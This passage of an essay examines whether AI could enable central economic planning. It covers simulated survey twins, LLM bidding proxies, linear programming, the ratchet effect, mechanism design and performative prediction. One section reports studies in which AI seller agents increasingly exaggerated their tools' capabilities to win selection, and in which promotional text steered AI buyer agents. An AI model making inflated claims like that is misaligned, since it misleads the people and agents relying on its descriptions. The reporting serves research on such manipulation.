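The detailed answers did help the twins tell people apart, but the correlation between twins and humans was still weak. It was 0.20, against 0.15 with demographics alone, and would be 1 if the twins ranked everyone perfectly. The twins also varied less than the humans on 154 of the 164 measures, and they were more accurate for richer and better-educated people. A planner estimating an average would learn about as much from a sample of ten real people as from all those twins.

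Most of those results come from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, although several newer models did no better. More recent work is more encouraging. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since updated with the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, an AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Simulations given the interviews and survey answers matched 72.8% of people's responses to other questions in a long-running social survey, compared with 60.4% for simulations given only demographics. People themselves gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so the simulations came fairly close to the practical limit. They also resembled their own person more than a generic simulation, which Peng and colleagues' twins did not.

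A long interview may not be necessary. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each transcript, the accuracy of simulations that used the interview alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) concludes that detailed twins can be built from existing survey data, in its case a German household panel. A government could therefore build twins of many people without interviewing them again.

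The interviews did not help predict choices that cost money. Participants played five games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to give a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fullest simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Simulations that used only demographics missed by 0.27, and guessing the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later. The simulations' choices were too close to those of a player who cared only about earnings.

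This matters for a planner because a price records what people give up to get something, which an opinion in a survey doesn't. The games are an imperfect stand-in for shopping, since they measure generosity and trust, and records of past purchases might predict shopping much better. But two hours of someone talking about their life didn't improve the predictions at all, and that is far more information than most planners could hope to get.

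Simulations also need fresh information from real people. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) built twins of chief financial officers that predicted individual executives' survey answers, and did so best when given the same person's earlier answers. The paper concludes that the twins complement the survey but can't replace it. Some simulators also learn from prices. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to explain price movements in prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, and the model became better at simulating individuals it had never seen. This gives some support to Pirrong's argument that planning would destroy the prices a planner learns from. However, a state could abolish the market in tin and still allow betting on elections.

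### Asking people through a model

A planner could also ask people what they want and let a model do the tedious part. The hard part is usually valuing combinations, since someone furnishing a flat may want a table only if she also gets the chairs. Six items make 64 possible bundles, counting the empty one, and 30 items make more than a billion. The computer scientist Noam Nisan and the economist Ilya Segal proved that if people's values can take any form, finding the best allocation can require a number of bids that grows exponentially with the number of items.

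In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) gave each bidder in an auction a language model as a go-between. The model questions the bidder, estimates what various bundles are worth to her and sends bids to the auctioneer, who works out an allocation and prices. If she would prefer a different bundle at those prices, the model revises her bids and the auction runs again.

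They tested this on 27 simulated bidders in nine auctions of six items each, such as tablets or jars of jam. An older method needed about ten exchanges with each bidder to reach 75% of the highest possible total value. A model that guessed the values of bundles it hadn't asked about needed four, and one that also began with an open question needed two. The older method was slightly quicker at learning values exactly, so the models mainly help in getting a rough answer quickly.

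*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies the assignment of university courses, which students don't buy with money. Each student writes one paragraph about what she wants, and a language model uses it to answer a long series of questions for her about which timetable she would prefer. The model answered correctly more than 71% of the time. Using its answers raised the value of the courses students received by 19.3%, compared with using only the ratings they had entered in an ordinary form. Asking the students 20 of those questions directly raised it by 14.2%.

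These students were simulated too. A language model wrote their paragraphs from a list of numerical preferences, so they knew exactly what they wanted and described it honestly. Every course had unlimited places, which removed the competition that makes allocation difficult. The bidders in Huang and colleagues' auctions were just as cooperative.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each, then bought and sold real belongings for them with no further instructions. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and 46% of the participants said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent matched his taste very well but had no information that he already owned a particular snowboard, and it bought him an identical one.

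Anthropic also ran trial versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. But people rated the fairness of their deals almost the same whichever model they had, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. If a planner's model misjudged some people's wishes in a similar way, a satisfaction survey might not reveal it.

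All three systems kept some form of price. Huang and colleagues' bidders stated values in dollars, and Claude's agents haggled over prices. The course system gives students roughly equal budgets of artificial money and searches for prices at which their choices nearly match the places available. The experiments therefore show that AI can make it much easier for people to bid, but they give little evidence about how a planner would perform without bids.

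### The bank manager's judgement

Even a complete recording of a conversation may leave out what a participant understood. The Cosmos Institute imagines a bank manager meeting a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. From his posture, the rhythm of his speech and the difference from earlier meetings, she senses that something is wrong, but she takes this in as a single impression and couldn't list the clues.

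A planner might answer that a model trained on video and sound could learn to spot the same trouble, whether or not it experiences anything. Self-driving cars are an encouraging precedent. The Cosmos Institute replies that driving mostly involves physical movement, while the manager has to interpret a person's intentions. It adds that somebody has to choose what to record. A bank might keep the transcript, the accounts and the outcome of the loan but not the handshake or the pauses, and a model trained on those files would reflect what the person choosing the records thought mattered.

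The distinction between driving and interpreting people does little to settle the matter, because a bank needs to know who will repay, and a model might predict that without understanding anyone. The point about recording is better, but it also applies to the manager, who notices some things, misses others, and may distrust people for bad reasons. The strongest part of the objection is that she takes part in the conversation. If the owner hesitates, she can ask about his largest customer, and a recording can't show how he would have answered a question nobody asked. She also has a reason to ask, because her reputation suffers if she is wrong.

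A bank could test much of this. It could record its loan meetings and ask the manager in the room to forecast whether the owner will repay. A second manager and a model would each make the same forecast from the recording alone, and another model would make one after interviewing the owner. The bank would have to grant a random share of the requests regardless of the forecasts, because it can't observe whether the owners it refuses would have repaid. If the manager in the room forecast better than the manager with the recording, the recording would be missing something useful. If the interviewing model forecast as well as the manager in the room, the bank could make that decision without her.

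The bank would have to repeat the test after a shock, such as the port town losing its weekly ship, because the Cosmos Institute worries most about moments when the old categories stop fitting. The bank would lose money on some bad loans, but it could run the experiment. It could do so only while it still employed managers to compare with the model, so a planner that had already replaced its managers could not run the same test.

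## Computing the allocation

Even a planner that has settled its objective and gathered every fact it needs still has to work out which plan is best. A small case can be solved by hand, and the solution yields prices as well as a plan, even though the aim was only to find the plan.

### A plan for bread and tools

A small economy makes crates of bread and sets of tools. Its planners value a crate of bread at 3 points and a set of tools at 5. Bread takes one hour of labour and one unit of energy per crate, while tools take two hours and one unit per set. The economy has 100 hours of labour and 70 units of energy. If b is the amount of bread and t the amount of tools, the planners want to make 3b + 5t as large as possible while keeping to two limits:

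- Labour: b + 2t ≤ 100
- Energy: b + t ≤ 70

Mathematicians call this a linear program, because the objective and the limits are all weighted sums. In such a problem, one of the best plans always lies at a corner, where limits meet, so the planners only have to compare a few candidates:

| Plan | Labour used | Energy used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 bread, no tools | 70 | 70 | 210 |
| No bread, 50 tools | 100 | 50 | 250 |
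| 40 bread, 30 tools | 100 | 70 | 270 |

Making only bread leaves 30 hours of labour idle, and making only tools leaves 20 units of energy idle. The mixture uses up both.

The shadow price of labour is the value that one more hour would add to the best plan. With that hour, the best plan becomes 39 bread and 31 tools, worth 272, so the shadow price of labour is 2. With one more unit of energy instead, the best plan is 42 bread and 29 tools, worth 271, so the shadow price of energy is 1.

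These prices also prove that no better plan exists. At 2 for labour and 1 for energy, the inputs to a crate of bread cost 3 and the inputs to a set of tools cost 5, the same values the planners assign to the products. Any plan is therefore worth what its inputs cost. All the economy's inputs together cost 2 × 100 + 1 × 70 = 270, so no plan can be worth more than that.

The planners set out to choose quantities, but their calculation also produced prices. An engineer could use these prices without seeing the plan, much as Hayek's tin buyers use the price of tin. Suppose she designs a pump worth 6 points that takes three hours of labour and one unit of energy. At these prices its inputs are worth 7 points, so making it would displace bread and tools worth more than the pump.

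Shadow prices depend on the objective, however. If the planners valued bread at 4 points, the best plan would still be 40 bread and 30 tools, but the price of labour would fall to 1 and the price of energy would rise to 3. Two planners could therefore agree on every quantity and still disagree about what an hour of work is worth. The prices also hold only over a limited range. Once the economy has 140 hours of labour, another hour is worth nothing, because there is no spare energy for it to use.

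The planners could not produce the plan by announcing these prices alone. Bread exactly breaks even, so a bakery that knew only the prices would have no reason to bake 40 crates instead of 10. (A real bakery's costs usually rise as it nears capacity, which helps determine how much it bakes.) In this economy, the planners would have to announce quantities as well.

### Goods that go into other goods

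The bread and tools went straight to the people who wanted them, but much of what an economy makes goes into other products. The economist Wassily Leontief's input-output equation allows for this:

x = Ax + d

The total output of each good (x) has to cover what producers use up (Ax) plus what goes to people (d). The table A lists the inputs each good requires, much like a recipe book. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, gives the example of a cake, which takes half a kilo of sugar, three eggs, two hours of labour and so on.

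Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for machinery. People want 90 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. Making those amounts would use up 5 tonnes of steel and 45 of coal, so the planners order these too. Making the extra uses up another 4.5 tonnes of steel and 2.5 of coal. Each round adds less, and the totals settle at 100 tonnes of each.

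Planners at Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, tried to balance sources and uses by hand in much this way. According to Samothrakis, they needed months of back and forth to plan only part of the economy.

The equation makes a plan consistent, but it takes the list of final goods as given and has only one recipe for each. If steelmakers could use either coal or electricity, the planners would have to choose between recipes, which would turn the problem back into a linear program with a shadow price for every good. Samothrakis adds that the recipes cover only products that somebody has already invented, so planners who worked from the tables of 2023 would have "a perfect 2023 economy" in 2030.

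### Whether a planner can do without prices

*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that if people know their own values and a planner doesn't, any exchange of messages that always finds the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices that support it. At these prices, everyone would choose what the allocation gives them, and no other allocation would bring in more revenue. This means that, in one important sense, AI can't do what Sandbu hopes and transcend price information.

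For example, suppose a planner has one oven to give to either a bakery or a pottery. After asking some questions, it learns that the oven is worth at least $500 to the bakery and at most $400 to the pottery. The oven should go to the bakery, and any price between $400 and $500 supports that decision, because the bakery would pay it and the pottery wouldn't.

Now suppose the answers didn't establish such a price. The bakery's value might be as low as $300 and the pottery's as high as $400. Each business answered from its own knowledge alone, so both of these could be true at once, and then the oven should go to the pottery. The planner therefore can't be sure of its decision until the answers give it a price. Nisan and Segal's proof extends this argument to any number of people and possible allocations.

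The proof assumes that people can express their values in money and that payments can compensate those who lose out. It also assumes that everybody tells the truth, so prices are needed here for reasons other than encouraging honesty.

The prices can differ from person to person, and every bundle of items may need its own. The communication required can therefore grow exponentially with the number of items, even if the planner only wants to guarantee a better result than selling everything as one lot. Markets with one price per item can't always find the best allocation either. The problem is much easier if the items are substitutes for one another, because one price per item is then enough. If the items are identical, a few messages will get very close to the best allocation.

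Under the theorem, a planner can abolish money, private owners and trade, but it must still collect the information that supporting prices contain. Segal later described the result as formalising Hayek's insight about prices. The theorem assumes that only people themselves know their values, so it does not strictly apply to a planner that predicts those values instead of asking about them. But if its predictions were complete, the planner could immediately calculate supporting prices from them.

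AI may help most by making partial predictions of people's values. Nisan and Segal conclude that the only hope of avoiding enormous communication is to know in advance what kind of values people are likely to have. The language models in Huang and colleagues' simulated auctions supplied some of that knowledge.

### How large a plan computers can solve

Some limits on computing apply no matter how fast the machine is. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every economy its formal language can describe, whether some allocation would achieve a given objective. Particular economies can still be easy to plan, as the one with bread and tools was. The practical dispute is about how long it would take to compute a plan for a real country.

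The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have argued since around 1990 that computers are fast enough. For an economy with 10 million products, the standard textbook method of solving x = Ax + d would need about 10²¹ calculations, which would have taken a mid-1980s supercomputer about 1.5 million years. Working in rounds, as with the steel and coal, cuts this to about three years if 20 rounds are enough. Nearly all the entries in the recipe book are zeros, because each product directly uses only a small fraction of the others. If each uses about 100, a program that skips the zeros can finish in about 17 minutes on the same machine.

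Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* also presents an algorithm that balances a plan in time proportional to N log N, where N measures the size of the economy. Balancing a plan for 10 billion products would then take only about 1,400 times as long as balancing one for 10 million.

Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, came to the opposite conclusion, largely because he asked for more. He wanted the best plan, where solving x = Ax + d gives only a consistent one. For a linear program with n variables and m limits, the fastest methods with a guarantee needed a number of steps proportional to

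(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where ε is how far the answer may fall short of the best. If the number of limits grows along with the number of variables, this is roughly n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

Shalizi started from an estimate that the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983. Good commercial software could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, and he generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in two cities as two goods. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables, and the solving time grows from one second to about a thousand years.

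Shalizi also considered several ways to reduce the computing time. Accepting a rougher plan saves very little, because ε enters the formula only through a logarithm. As far as anyone knew, computing only the prices and letting firms do the rest took as long as computing the whole plan. Splitting the economy into pieces and solving each separately would be fast, but the plan for each piece would leave out what the others needed. He pointed out that each computer would then be very much like a firm, and the mismatches between them like "the anarchy of the market".

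Solvers have since passed the size that worried him. In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) solved a linear program with 13.6 billion variables in about 32 minutes on 76 graphics processors.

They used a different kind of method, one that takes many simple steps suited to graphics processors. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) explains that newer solvers work this way, while most older ones use simplex or interior-point methods. Researchers had long thought the newer approach too inaccurate for general use. The program keeps a trial plan, along with a trial price for each resource limit. It increases the planned output of anything worth more than its inputs cost and reduces the output of anything worth less. Then it raises the price of any resource the plan overuses,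 lowers the price of any it underuses, and repeats the process.

If the bread and tools economy began with a price of 1 for both labour and energy, tools would cost 3 and be worth 5. The program would add tools until labour ran short, and the price of labour would then rise. This is close to the rule Lange gave his Central Planning Board in 1936, except that a computer can go through thousands of rounds before production starts. *D-PDLP* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divided these steps among several processors. Deza and colleagues also kept the data divided throughout, so no single machine had to hold the whole problem.

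Their record problem still differs greatly from a national plan. They generated it artificially, with 34 commodities, 20,000 factories for each, 20,000 warehouses and five stores. It has only about 2 million limits, while Shalizi's plan would need at least one for each product in each place, or about 12 billion. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. One test problem, about locating sources of heat, took eight hours although it had 1/430 as many variables as the record problem, and a harder version of the same size remained unsolved. Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years was therefore far too pessimistic for some problems of that size, but nobody has shown that a national plan would be one of them.

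In *Planned Economies* (2021), a set of notes he updated in 2025, Shalizi still gives scale and the choice of objective as the main obstacles. The economist Suresh Naidu thinks Shalizi may well be right about scale. But in his slides, *The Evidence-based Policy Path to Socialism*, Naidu suggests that the economy might consist of blocks with few connections between them, or might follow a fairly small number of underlying patterns. Either would make planning much easier, though the blocks would help markets too.

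In a linear program, half a steel mill also makes half as much steel for half the cost. A planner choosing which of 60 possible mills to build has more than a billion billion combinations to consider. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) explains that for the hardest problems of this general kind, nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. Two of the problems Deza and colleagues solved came from planning container shipping routes, but they were simplified to allow fractions where a real shipping line needs whole numbers.

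This difficulty matters less when planning is compared with markets. Shalizi notes that large fixed costs also undermine the proofs that markets allocate resources efficiently. Hamilton and colleagues point out that an optimum that takes too long to compute is irrelevant in practice. A planner would only have to do better than a market, which is a lower standard than finding the best possible plan.

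Many participants in the debate no longer regard computing as the main obstacle. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) says that even opponents of planning accept this, and now object that a planner wouldn't know what to compute. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, trace the argument to the economist Enrico Barone, who showed in 1908 that planners could in principle calculate an efficient plan if they already knew every efficient production method. Followers of Mises and Hayek reply that firms discover those methods by competing in markets. Dapprich and Greenwood think better computers keep the question open, because planning might come to do some of this discovery.

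### Who writes the equations

None of these solvers is a foundation model. A solver takes equations and returns numbers, and it can show that the numbers are right. Deza and colleagues checked their largest solution separately against the original limits, to a tolerance of one part in a million.

A foundation model in a planning office could read a ministry's files, turn them into equations, call the solver and explain the result to a minister. The weak point is turning the files into equations. Suppose the model misreads one line and records that a set of tools takes one hour of labour instead of two. The solver would correctly recommend 70 sets of tools and no bread, for a total of 350 points, and would give labour a shadow price of zero. Carrying out the plan would take 140 hours of labour in an economy that has 100, but checking the solution against the equations would not reveal the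 error.

This also affects how to count independent planners. Using the same solver makes a hundred organisations hardly more alike than using the same brand of calculator would. But if one foundation model writes all their equations, they share its judgement about which options exist, what limits apply and what each option is worth.

### Kantorovich, Soviet networks and Cybersyn

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming in the late 1930s, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide work among its machines. He hoped to extend the method to the whole economy. As Shalizi explains, Kantorovich avoided having to value each product by assuming a "given assortment", for instance three nappies for every towel. Somebody has to choose that assortment before anyone can calculate how many such sets the economy could make.

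Kantorovich also complained that Leontief's tables lumped together too much of the economy to be useful for planning. The Soviet input-output model of 1960 covered 157 products, compared with the 12 million in Shalizi's estimate. *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024) reports that Soviet economists put great effort into such models from the end of the 1950s, with quite modest practical results. Shalizi writes that Kantorovich's optimal plan for the whole economy never came close to being tried.

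Other Soviet scientists wanted to link the country's computers. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a military computer scientist, proposed that the armed forces' machines also help manage the civilian economy. His superiors rejected the idea and he lost his post. Glushkov's network, first proposed in 1962, was to have a centre in Moscow, as many as 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 terminals at workplaces. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters blames its failure largely on ministries that fought to protect their own power. In 1970 the leadership backed separate computer centres but not the national network to join them.

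Nobody built the full network, so the project's failure is weak evidence about whether the computing would have worked. A working network would also have carried any false figures the factories chose to report.

Under President Salvador Allende, Chile built at least part of Project Cybersyn. The British management theorist Stafford Beer and a Chilean team used telex machines to collect production figures from nationalised factories. A computer in Santiago compared the figures with expected values and flagged unusual ones. The factory then had some time to fix the problem before the alert went to a higher level.

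*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) draws on the historian Eden Medina to describe Cybersyn as a feedback system in which people still made the decisions. It did not calculate an optimal plan for Chile. Its best-known success depended much more on fast messages than on computing. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to direct the trucks it still had.

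### A simulated contest between a planner and a market

Fernández Salguero also examines a simulation in which a planner and two markets compete in the same invented economies. Each economy has 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner receives a slightly inaccurate estimate of what people want, solves x = Ax + d, and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. The better market has smoother prices and more hedging, which the program represents as extra supply.

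A separate part of the program gives each system a loss, where lower is better. The loss combines eleven things, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption, pollution and violations of rights. The program repeats the scoring with 25 different sets of weights. These are the average losses in ten training economies and in five "holdout" economies kept back for testing:

| | Planner | Ordinary market | Better market |
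|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Holdout | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

The planner won in every economy and under every set of weights. It also won in 100 additional economies, and five searches for conditions that would make it lose found none.

The planner's complete victory is suspicious, and Fernández Salguero shows that much of it came from the rules. The program assigns each firm to a sector at random. In the economy he examined, this left 61 of the 150 sectors without a firm, and no firm could move into them. The planner, however, set a production target for every sector. Generating more economies with the same program can't correct this, because they start with about 59 empty sectors on average.

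The planner had several other advantages:

- It received the full recipe book, every sector's capacity and a summary of local information that was supposed to be hard to centralise.
- Its score for violating rights was fixed at zero, whatever it did.
- The scoring compared its total output with what people wanted, without subtracting what producers would use up. In the steel and coal example, this would count all 100 tonnes of steel as available to people, when only 90 are.
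- Four of the five kinds of holdout economy had already appeared in training.

One flaw favoured the market. Its firms didn't have to buy the inputs listed in the recipe book, so a shortage of steel never stopped them from making machines. Fernández Salguero thinks that, on balance, the flaws still strongly favoured the planner.

The simulation provides good evidence that balancing a plan is quick. In a separate test with 2,600 sectors, 90 rounds of the calculation took about 0.008 seconds. So if somebody supplies the recipe book, Lange's prediction of a solution in "less than a second" holds for a problem of that size.

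Its most dramatic result comes from an imagined fuel shortage, in which the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet and the better market left 67%. But the planner had a rule that raised essential supplies towards 94% of demand whenever capacity allowed, while the market had no emergency measures. A fairer test would give the market some too, such as strategic reserves, rationing or emergency government purchases. It would also have both sides draw inputs from the same production network, and let new firms enter empty sectors if they paid the setup cost.

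## Getting truthful reports, effort and new products

Fernández Salguero's simulation gave the planner each sector's capacity. A real planner has to get that figure from the people who run that sector, and they know their answer will affect what the planner demands of them next year.

Supporters of planning accept that computers alone can't solve this. In a passage quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*, Cockshott and Cottrell wrote in 1993 that planning also needs "the right measures and incentives", so that people gain by supplying accurate information.

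### Why a factory hides what it can make

Suppose a Soviet factory can make 120 machines in a good year and 105 in a year when a supplier delivers late. Half of all years are good. The target is 100, and the director earns a bonus of 500 roubles for meeting it, plus 10 roubles for every extra machine. The planners then raise the target to the highest output the factory has reported.

In a good year, the director could report 120 machines and collect 700 roubles. But the target would then be 120, and he would miss it half the time, so his expected bonus would fall to 250 a year. If he reports 100 every year, he always gets 500. Over five years he can expect 1,700 roubles if he reports honestly and 2,500 if he conceals the extra capacity. The planner's computer will then find the best plan for a factory that can make 100 machines, and a sixth of the real capacity will go unused.

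Economists call this the ratchet effect. Soviet planners called their practice "planning from the achieved level". According to Linz's *Ratchet Effect*, the bonus for meeting the output plan was worth 40% to 60% of a manager's monthly salary. Managers ordered more materials than they needed, saved some for later, and hid extra output or sold it privately. During perestroika, the reforms of the late 1980s, the government lengthened the plan period to five years to relieve the pressure, but annual targets still largely determined the bonus and the ratchet effect continued.

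Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance to set future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning". The economist David Granick used statistics to argue that Soviet planners didn't do this. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* replies with East German data, in which planners adjusted targets partly in response to performance. Keren, Miller and Thornton, in *The Ratchet*, found that under the standard Soviet bonus scheme, this ratchet typically keeps a factory below its capacity, but not always.

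Managers who couldn't meet a target had reason to exaggerate their output. Russians called the fictional goods in a plan report *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison (2010) studied them in *Forging Success*, using court and party records. A buyer would notice if goods didn't arrive, so the supplier often needed the buyer to join in the lie. Local officials also had a motive to cover up the lie, because they won promotion by reporting that everyone below them had fulfilled the plan. After a secret decree in 1946, courts convicted 242 of the 249 people charged in the first few months, and some offenders received death sentences.

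The worst scandal came in 1961, after Riazan province promised enormous increases in meat deliveries. Officials there and in other regions counted the same meat several times as it moved between provinces, and reported future deliveries as completed.

AI would make false reports of meat production much easier to catch. A model with access to delivery records and slaughterhouse power bills could detect that the same carcasses had crossed a border twice. Hidden capacity is harder to detect, because there is no record of what a machine would have made if it had run faster. A planner could compare similar factories and investigate the slow ones, but the directors all have the same reason to run their factories slowly.

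Competition for people seems to work better. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010) had people play workers and firms over two rounds. In a single round, talented workers earned most by producing 100 units and the others by producing 50, but a firm that saw a worker produce 100 could demand a higher fee from them in the next round. Talented workers often held back when the pairs had to stay together, but this nearly disappeared when players could switch partners, whether there were too many firms or too many workers. Roland and Sekkat, in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market*, likewise connect the ratchet to the state being the only employer of managers, since directors who can't work elsewhere have good reason to hide their ability. They argue that a sizeable private sector would help.

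### Paying for the truth

Economists also look for rules under which people gain nothing by lying, in a field called mechanism design. One of the field's goals is to find the institutions that best limit the losses caused by private information, according to the public information for the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics.

Suppose a planner has one open slot on a truck to the port. The slot is worth $1,000 to a cannery, $700 to a furniture maker and $400 to a brewery. If the planner gives it to whoever claims to value it most, all three will exaggerate. In a second-price auction, each firm submits a bid, and the highest bidder gets the slot but pays the second-highest bid.

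If everyone is honest, the cannery pays 7 for something worth 10 to it and gains 3. If it wrote 15, it would still pay 7, and if it wrote 6, it would lose the slot. The furniture maker could win by writing 11, but would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to it. Each firm does best by telling the truth, whatever the others write.

The payment of 7 is also the shadow price of a slot, since a second slot would let the planner carry the furniture too and add 7 to the total value. A planner that already knew the three values could calculate this price without charging anybody, but here it learns the values only because the winner has to pay. Nisan and Segal's theorem shows that a planner must collect the information contained in prices even if everyone is honest. If people can lie, somebody may also have to pay those prices.

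Firms could also pay in artificial money, as in the system for assigning university courses, so that the richest firm doesn't always win. But they would have to want that money for other purposes, or they would give up nothing of value by bidding it.

Even this auction has weaknesses. If the furniture maker agrees to stay out, the cannery pays only 4. The planner might also use the cannery's bid of 10 to set a minimum price of 9 next week, which would cut the cannery's gain from 3 to 1. A cannery that expects this will bid less today, which is the ratchet effect again.

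The truck slot was also an easy case because the planner owned it. Suppose instead that a haulier would sell a used truck for $50,000 or more, a baker would pay up to $60,000, and neither knows the other's figure. To keep both honest in the same way, the baker should pay the haulier's stated $50,000 and the haulier should receive the baker's stated $60,000, so somebody else has to supply the missing $10,000.

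In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade while leaving both people free to refuse and requiring no subsidy. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller who each know only their own value, where the two values are independent and it is uncertain which is higher. For example, if each value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100,000, the best rule without a subsidy allows a trade only when the buyer's value is at least $25,000 higher, so the haulier keeps his truck. This rule captures about 84% of the possible gains.

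This limits markets as well as planners, and real markets can do even worse. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* points out that ordinary auctions with several buyers and sellers can settle into patterns with very little trade. The loss usually shrinks as more people take part, because each person then has less influence on the price. A state planner could also order the haulier to sell, or pay the $10,000 out of taxes. An AI that could predict both values wouldn't need to ask, but the haulier and the baker would then have a reason to influence its predictions.

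### When people adapt to the predictor

Two ideas from the 1970s describe how people's reactions can make such predictions fail. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a lending model favours firms that hold plenty of spare parts, because such firms used to be careful, careless firms will buy spare parts to get loans. The American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past behaviour can also disappear when policy changes. Bakeries may keep two weeks' flour because deliveries are unreliable. If a planner sees these stocks and promises emergency deliveries to any bakery that runs out, the bakeries will stop keeping such large stocks.

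Researchers in machine learning study a more general case called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it is about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model's predictions alter people's behaviour, and this behaviour becomes the data for the next version of the model. The usual measure of a model's error then becomes

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

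where θ stands for the model's settings and ℓ is the size of its error on one case. In ordinary machine learning the data come from a fixed source, D. Here the source is D(θ), because using the model changes the data.

Suppose a fifth of canning firms would close if nobody made a forecast. Lenders withdraw credit when they see a forecast of closures, so the share that closes is 0.2 + 0.5f, where f is the forecast share. A model trained on data from before there were forecasts predicts 20%, and 30% close. Developers retrain it on the new data, it predicts 30%, and 35% close. After enough retraining, it predicts that 40% will close, and 40% do.

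The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this kind of feedback ruled out reliable economic forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts how later scholars answered him by showing that a forecast that matches its own consequences must exist as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, goes further and proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, but that such predictions are often undesirable. The 40% forecast is an example. An auditor would find no error in it, although half the closures happened because lenders believed it.

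The damage depends on how many lenders follow the model. If only a fifth of them did, the share that closed would be 0.2 + 0.1f, and the forecast would settle at about 22%. Real predictions can have this kind of influence too. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites evidence that estimates from Zillow, an American property website, directly affect what homes sell for.

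### Writing to win a model's recommendation

People can also change what they write once they know a model will read it. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two simulated markets, each with ten real software tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. Sellers' AI agents wrote the tool descriptions, and other AI agents read them to choose a tool. The researchers told the sellers' agents only to get their tools selected more often, and did not mention honesty or exaggeration.

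Sellers played by all five models claimed more and more in their tool descriptions, including data that the tools usually failed to return. Buyers still mostly chose capable tools with four of the models, but sellers played by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash copied one another until their descriptions no longer distinguished good tools from bad. Buyers' success in the Amazon market then fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random.

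Other experiments measured the effect of such text. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added one promotional sentence to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. With each of six sentences, the models chose the promoted product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to bring this down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had an AI agent rewrite product descriptions once. This raised a product's market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, though the gain was significant in only a quarter of the experiments.

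*E-GEO* (2025) reports that, with a simple defence, models ranked products higher for better content rather than for manipulation. In *Toolflation*, a one-sentence instruction to claim only what their tools return kept sellers' exaggeration mild. But sellers write their own agents' instructions and may leave this one out. Tang and colleagues suggest publishing each tool's test results beside its description so buyers can check the claims.

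A ministry that used a model to choose between funding requests would face the same problem, since the applicants would have models too. The ministry could check claims about a factory's past output, but it couldn't check an applicant's claim, which might be sincere, that millions of people will want a product that doesn't exist yet.

### Discovering what nobody knows yet

Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of his 1968 lecture, argues that the purpose of market competition is to discover facts that would otherwise remain unknown, including which things are scarce and which are goods at all. He compared it to a sporting event or an exam, which would be absurd to hold if everyone knew the winner in advance. He conceded that an economy could produce more if someone could feed a computer all the knowledge that anybody has or could acquire, but he thought it unfair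 to judge markets by a standard that nobody knows how to reach.

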